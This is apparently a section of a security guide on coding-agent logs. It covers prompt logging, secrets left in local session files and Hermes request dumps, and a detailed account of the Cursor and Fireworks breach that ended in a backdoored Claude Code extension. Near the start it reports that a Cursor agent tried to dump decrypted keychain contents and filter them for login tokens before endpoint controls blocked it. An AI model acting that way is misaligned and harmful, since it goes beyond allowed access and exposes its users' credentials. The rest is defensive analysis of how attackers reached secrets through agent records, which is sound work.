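The published evidence comes from endpoint monitoring and doesn't include what the user asked Claude Code to do. A request to make the advertising dashboard available from a phone would have supported the innocent explanation but not proved it, because an intruder with access to the account could have typed the same request. Asking the Mac's owner would also have helped.

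Other alerts in the same investigation show that normal and dangerous actions can look similar. Claude Code sometimes reads its own login token from the Mac's keychain, which resembles credential theft but is documented behaviour. On a different machine, a Cursor agent tried to dump decrypted keychain contents and filter them for login tokens to other services, but endpoint controls blocked the attempt.

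The endpoint records from the Mac also contained the username and password, because both were part of a command. Secrets kept out of agent logs can therefore still reach the security team's systems through endpoint records.

### Whether to log prompts

OpenAI tells companies to keep prompt logging off unless their policy explicitly permits it, because prompts can contain source code and sensitive data. OpenAI turned it on for its own staff, which its policy may well permit, and owenlin0 calls raw prompts acceptable for security work. A company that keeps the default, with prompt logging off, will have a much less informative log than OpenAI has.

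The best argument for logging prompts is that they explain the agent's actions, which is the main reason to collect agent logs. OpenAI's triage agent starts from the original request. Without that request, an analyst has a list of commands and approvals, which is only slightly more useful than the endpoint record.

The argument against logging prompts is that developers paste customer complaints, personal remarks and other material into them. Most of this will never matter to an investigation, but a central log would keep all of it. With Codex, hiding prompts protects less than an administrator might expect, because the log still contains tool output.

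A company could instead leave prompts out of the central log and fetch the session record from the laptop when an alert justifies it. It would then collect prompts only from sessions under investigation. However, the record may be gone if an intruder has deleted it or the agent has removed it on schedule, so companies with especially sensitive systems may still prefer to log prompts centrally and let only a few investigators read them.

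In Claude Code, turning on prompt logging also turns on logging of the model's replies. An administrator who wants to log only the prompts has to turn off reply logging separately.

### Records left on the developer's machine

Agents keep records locally even when central export is turned off. The files that SpecterOps surveyed in August 2026 include login tokens, conversations, and lists of recent sessions, trusted folders, permission rules and connected MCP servers.

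These files are useful to an intruder even if they contain no passwords. A session log can contain the names of the company's important servers and details of how it deploys software. The permission rules show what the agent may do without asking, and the list of recent sessions shows which projects are active. An intruder could learn all this by reading a few files, which is harder to detect than exploring the network. SpecterOps mapped where the files are and what they can contain, but it didn't measure how many developers' machines hold usable secrets.

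This kind of theft is hard to detect because copying a file only requires reading it, and standard monitoring focuses on changes. On macOS, the usual file events don't confirm that a program read a file. Windows can record reads, but only after an administrator turns on auditing for the relevant folders. Linux can record them too, but this generates a very large number of events. SpecterOps provides settings for each system. A reasonable compromise is to monitor reads only for the login files and session folders.

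When a request to a model provider failed, Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, saved a copy for debugging. Many users probably didn't know about these request dumps. *Security Issue*, a report on the project's tracker, warned that they contained the API key as well as the conversation history and system prompt. In *fix*, officialasishkumar proposed leaving out the Authorization header, which contains the key.

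The request dumps became more dangerous when users shared their profiles. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes about its work, describes an October notice about Hermes's export feature. The feature left out files that obviously contained secrets, such as `.env` and the session transcripts, but included the request dumps. Foma found seven dumps on its own installation, each with a working key. The tracker entries support the claim that dumps contained keys, but the details about the export come only from Foma.

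By 12 November, the development version of Hermes masked the key before it saved a dump. That doesn't change dumps already on disk, so users still have to delete them and replace any keys they contain.

### Redaction, access limits and retention

A company can reduce the harm from recorded secrets at several points. The database password from the earlier session is a useful test case for each.

Redaction at capture removes the password before the agent writes the event, so no later copy contains it. Cleaning files only at export misses any that are read another way, as Foma's experiment showed. Foma put a fake key in a Hermes dump and ran an incident-response script that reads dumps directly from disk. Hermes had by then added a filter to its export feature, but the script didn't use that feature, so the key appeared unchanged in its output.

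Secret scanners can miss made-up passwords like `FAKE-DB-PASS-1234`. A rule that masks whatever follows the word `password` would catch this one, but not if the agent had printed it without that word before it. Redaction at capture also permanently destroys evidence when it removes the wrong text.

**Redaction at the collector** lets a company apply one set of rules to all its agents and update them quickly. However, a logged password has already left the laptop before the collector redacts it, and the local session record still contains it. The rules also need updating when the log fields change. From version 2.1.287, Claude Code sends the prompt text in a second field, `prompt_text`, when prompt logging is on. A company whose rule deletes only the original `prompt` field would start storing prompts again after a routine update.

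**Access limits** keep the evidence intact and reduce the number of people who can read it, so they suit tool output that investigators may need in full. They don't help if someone steals an investigator's account or copies the whole store. They also have to cover the files on each machine. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hermes-Agent package* describes versions of Hermes before 0.16.0 that let every user of a computer read the stored conversation history.

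**Short retention** limits how much a thief can take at once. Claude Code deletes local session records after 30 days by default, and administrators can set a different period for everyone. The clean-up runs only when somebody uses Claude Code, so an unused laptop keeps its old records. Claude Code can report each clean-up in a `retention_sweep` event, which includes the number of expired files it failed to delete.

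Deleting a log doesn't protect a password that someone has already copied. If a security team finds a password in its logs, the team has to replace that password, however long the logs are kept. Deleting logs early can also hinder investigations, since a company may learn of a breach months after it began.

Companies can avoid much of this conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. Prompts and tool output contain most of the secrets, and investigators mainly need those records soon after an alert, so keeping them for a few weeks may be enough. Sandbox modes, approval decisions and software versions reveal much less, so a company could keep them for a year and use them to find when a machine's settings first drifted.

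## The Cursor breach: from stored agent sessions to a malicious extension

The maker of a coding agent can keep session traces, so a company that deletes its own agent logs on schedule may still have old sessions in storage it doesn't control. In October 2026, an attacker copied traces that Cursor had kept, found credentials in a few of them, and eventually planted a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, is the main source for how this happened.

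### From a vendor's key to the marketplace

Fireworks AI runs and trains AI models for other companies. Cursor shared data with it through a storage bucket, an online folder that programs open with a key. According to Cursor, the breach went as follows:

1. An attacker obtained the key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy data from the bucket.
2. The data included traces of coding agent sessions. A small number contained credentials that nobody had redacted.
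3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor uses internally. The attacker found archived source code there, along with customer support conversations, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used a credential from the internal data to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace.
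5. Developers who requested those versions that day could receive an altered copy.

Read-only access to the bucket shared with the vendor was enough for the attacker, because some of the files contained credentials for other systems. The key to the bucket was therefore as dangerous as the most powerful working credential stored in it.

Cursor hasn't said whose credentials gave access to its internal services. They probably belonged to its own staff or systems, since a customer's API key wouldn't normally give access to Cursor's support desk. If so, the bucket held some of Cursor's own agent sessions along with its customers'.

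Cursor says its monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, but it doesn't say when that happened or when the bucket was copied. It lists the detection before the malicious extension. If the list is in chronological order, the attacker still had a working marketplace credential after Cursor had started revoking others. The last attacker activity Cursor saw was on 1 November, and Cursor blocked it.

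### Historical traces and Privacy Mode

The stolen traces were mostly from 2025. Cursor kept them for offline analysis and had permission to use them for model training. They weren't live monitoring exports like the OpenTelemetry logs described earlier, so a customer's logging settings would have made no difference. The attacker didn't get the requests users were sending to models at the time.

Cursor says the breach didn't affect customer code repositories, which means the attacker didn't open the repositories themselves. But a trace can contain code that an agent read or wrote, so some customer code may still have leaked.

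Privacy Mode, a Cursor setting, kept users' sessions out of this collection. All the traces in the bucket came from sessions with the setting off, and Cursor says the breach didn't affect Privacy Mode users' prompts and code. This protection was strong because the sessions weren't in the bucket to be copied, so it didn't depend on Fireworks' security or on a tool that recognises passwords.

Turning on Privacy Mode today may not remove earlier sessions. The setting also wouldn't have kept a password out of an email to Cursor's support team, and it offered no protection from the malicious extension, which any Cursor user could have received on 29 October.

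Turning off Privacy Mode doesn't count as drift as defined here, because Privacy Mode isn't a sandbox or approval setting. A company that relies on it should still check that it's enabled on every machine, because the consequences of a wrong setting may not appear until a year later.

### Why such small shares were enough

Cursor's figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
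|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.05% | Users outside Privacy Mode whose traces leaked | How many people appeared only in support emails or other internal data |
| Fewer than 0.01% | Customers whose API credentials leaked | What each credential could open |
| At most 5,000 | Users who requested the affected versions of the extension on 29 October | How many installed and ran a malicious copy |
| About 11 hours | How long the extension was available | How long its background scripts kept running on a developer's machine |

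Converting the percentages into numbers of people requires Cursor's total user and customer counts. Dividing one percentage by the other doesn't show that a fifth of the exposed users lost a credential, because both figures are upper limits and one customer may be a company with hundreds of users.

For the attacker, a small share was no obstacle, because the next step needed only one working credential for the right system. Suppose a bucket holds 50,000 traces, and one in 10,000 contains a working login to an internal service. Both numbers are invented. If the logins are spread at random, the chance that the bucket contains at least one is:

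1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

In practice, secrets cluster because one careless session may contain several. The true chance would therefore be somewhat lower for the same average. But a thief can search the whole bucket automatically with the same kind of scanner that defenders use.

The percentages also describe only the people whose data leaked at the start. The extension put a different group at risk, which was anyone who installed or updated it through Cursor on one day. That group could have included new customers with no traces in the bucket.

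### Fireworks' account of its own breaches

Fireworks reported two intrusions in October. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to reach variables in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. These variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October, the intruder reached Fireworks' development machines and ran unauthorised work there (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

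Either intrusion could have exposed Cursor's key. The first fits well because it involved stored customer secrets. It would also have given the attacker more than three weeks to get from the bucket to the marketplace, while the second would have left five days. Neither company has said which it was, and Fireworks hasn't explained how someone first got its internal credentials.

Fireworks says it has no evidence that prompts, outputs or other live model traffic leaked (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). It adds that several of its services keep no such data by default. Both statements can be true despite the loss of Cursor's agent sessions, because the sessions were in a bucket that Cursor used to share data, and Fireworks held the key to it. A customer that asks a vendor only how long it keeps data will overlook this risk. David recommends also asking what else the vendor can access.

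Fireworks links the early October intrusion to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. It did not say who was behind the second breach, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). An unnamed source told the reporters that that breach involved tens of thousands of files.

Planting a backdoor on developers' machines is a different kind of crime from reselling model access, although those machines would have held more credentials to sell. Cursor's attacker may also have bought the key. Greig cites Google researchers who found that some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others.

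Two other Fireworks customers, Uber and Notion, reported thefts. Uber says an attacker used a vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alerts never went off. Uber cut the connections on 9 October, the day the vendor notified it and two days after the attacker got in. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

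Attackers took AI chat transcripts that Fireworks had been classifying for Notion, which makes software for shared documents. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected and gives a timeline. On 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after that. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have customer data after all. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), by 17 November Notion had also reported exposed API keys for third-party services.

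Early notices understated the damage elsewhere too. In October, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' datasets or models, but on 9 November it reported that the first intruder had taken datasets and unfinished models from a limited number of accounts. Investigators often learn more as they go, so this isn't a sign of bad faith. But a customer that waits for a vendor's final report before cutting off the vendor's access may leave that access open for weeks.

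### The tampered extension

The malicious extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, describes it as an attempt to install a lasting backdoor. The extension tried to add the attacker's login key to the developer's machine, turn on remote login and open a connection the attacker could use to enter. It also sent details of the machine to the attacker's server.

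Developers had little chance of noticing the malicious copy because it had the same identifier as Anthropic's real extension and came from the marketplace they normally used. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the attacker had added 66 lines at the start of one file and left everything else unchanged, including the bundled official Claude Code program. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, describes an extension that gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection for remote login.

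The attacker's plan mostly failed when it came to turning on remote login. That requires administrator rights, which an editor extension doesn't have on most Windows and macOS machines. Cursor also found errors in the malicious code. The administrator requirement might not have protected a developer who had already turned on remote login.

The extension still added the attacker's key, installed background scripts and sent out information about the machine, including the names of environment variables but not their values. The names can show which services a developer uses but don't give access to them. Cursor warns that the attacker could have taken credentials later if the backdoor had worked, so it advises owners of affected machines to replace every credential on them.

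The coding errors were lucky, and the lack of administrator rights was a barrier only to the remote login that this attacker wanted. Because extensions usually have the developer's access to files, a simpler malicious extension could have copied SSH keys and API keys without opening a backdoor. The agent's sandbox wouldn't have stopped such an extension either, because it would have run in the editor.

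Accounts differ on how far the malicious copy spread. On 30 October, before Cursor had explained the attack, OpenSourceMalware said its sample came from Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Cursor says Open VSX never had the malware. If OpenSourceMalware were right, users of other editors that rely on Open VSX would also have been at risk.

Cursor's version is more likely because it comes from a two-week investigation that traced the files to Cursor's own cache. An outside analyst could easily mistake a cached copy for the original. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reported on 20 November that, according to Microsoft, neither its own marketplace nor Anthropic's npm package ever distributed the malicious copy. Microsoft also said Anthropic had confirmed that Anthropic's systems weren't compromised.

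Cursor also changed its own account. In its first notice, it named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. It added 2.1.312 in its November update. A security team that had checked only for 2.1.313 would have cleared machines running 2.1.312 too early.

Removing the extension doesn't remove the scripts it installed, and Cursor provides a clean-up program for each operating system. Rojas cites similar advice from the security company Sophos, which recommends finding every machine with Cursor and checking which version of the extension it had on 29 October. The attacker's server is offline, so the remaining scripts can't reach it, but the attacker's login key is still on every uncleaned machine.

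### What each remedy would have prevented

After the breach, Cursor replaced credentials, cut off Fireworks and rebuilt parts of its systems. The table shows which step in the attack each main remedy would have blocked if it had been in place earlier.

| Cursor's remedy | Link it addresses | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate Fireworks' key and end its access to shared data | Vendor's key to bucket | Yes, but only before the attacker copied the data |
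| Scan code repositories and other internal data for secrets | Traces to internal services, if the scans cover traces; internal data to marketplace | Possibly, if the scanner found every useful credential |
| Replace all credentials for internal systems | Traces to internal services; internal data to marketplace | Probably, if Cursor had done this regularly |
| Restrict the networks from which credentials work | Vendor's key to bucket; traces to internal services; internal data to marketplace | Probably, unless the attacker worked from an approved network |
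| Check every extension and rebuild the marketplace | Marketplace to developers | No, but frequent checks would have shortened the 11 hours |

Regularly replacing credentials would have been a simple and effective defence. Most of the traces were from 2025, so a credential found in one was probably at least nine months old when the attacker used it. If Cursor had replaced its credentials every three months, the attacker would most likely have found only expired ones. This wouldn't have protected customers whose own keys were in the traces, unless they had also replaced them.

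Network restrictions cover the most links. If a key works only from Fireworks' addresses, a thief can't use it from their own laptop. However, in the second Fireworks intrusion, the attacker was running programs on Fireworks' own development machines, so requests from there could have come from an approved address. Cursor also says it expanded these restrictions "where possible", so some of its service providers may not support them.

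The last step in the attack called for a different kind of check. Open VSX never had the altered files, so a program that compared each cached extension with the original in Open VSX could have detected them within minutes. Cursor ran a check like this after the attack and confirmed that all the other extensions were authentic. It would be more useful to run it routinely, before the marketplace delivers a file.

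One existing control that worked was Cursor's use of a separate code hosting system to release its editor. The attacker never accessed that system, and the keys that sign the releases didn't leak. If the same credentials had opened both systems, the attacker might have been able to tamper with the editor and reach far more than 5,000 people.

Cursor's other measures were mainly for recovery. It redeployed its production systems as a precaution, hired outside investigators and sent affected teams lists of the keys they needed to replace. It also asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them, which helps customers who are slow to respond.

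### Scanning stored traces or not keeping them

Cursor describes the leaked credentials as ones "that had not been redacted", which suggests it had already removed others. More scanning would help, but an attacker needs only one working credential, so the scanning has to be almost perfect. If a collection of traces contains 1,000 working credentials and a scanner removes 99% of them, ten remain. Scanners often do worse, and both of the ones Apiiro tested did.

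As with logs, scanning is most valuable when it leads someone to replace the credential, because another copy may exist in a support email or on the developer's laptop.

A vendor that doesn't store traces doesn't have to recognise the secrets in them, and it also protects source code and customer data that password scanners aren't built to detect. But it then can't use the sessions to train a better model or study how its agent fails. That is a serious loss for Cursor, which trains its own models. Users outside Privacy Mode had permitted Cursor to use their sessions this way, although few can have expected an outside company to hold a key to them a year later.

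Cursor could have reduced the loss while still keeping some traces, and without a tool that can recognise passwords. It could have deleted traces after six months, which would have removed most of what was in its bucket, or given Fireworks only a small sample for each job.

A vendor could also store conversations without the results of tool calls. The transcripts stolen from Notion didn't contain those results, but Notion still told affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat. For a coding agent, leaving out tool results would remove many more secrets, but it would also make the traces much less useful for training, because they would no longer show what the agent's commands did.

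Keeping the data in the customer's own environment does not always protect it. Uber did this, and the attacker signed in with the vendor's credentials.

A vendor should therefore first decide which traces it needs and how long to keep them, then scan the ones it keeps for credentials and have the owners replace any it finds. It should do the same with support messages, because users had also sent credentials to Cursor's support team.
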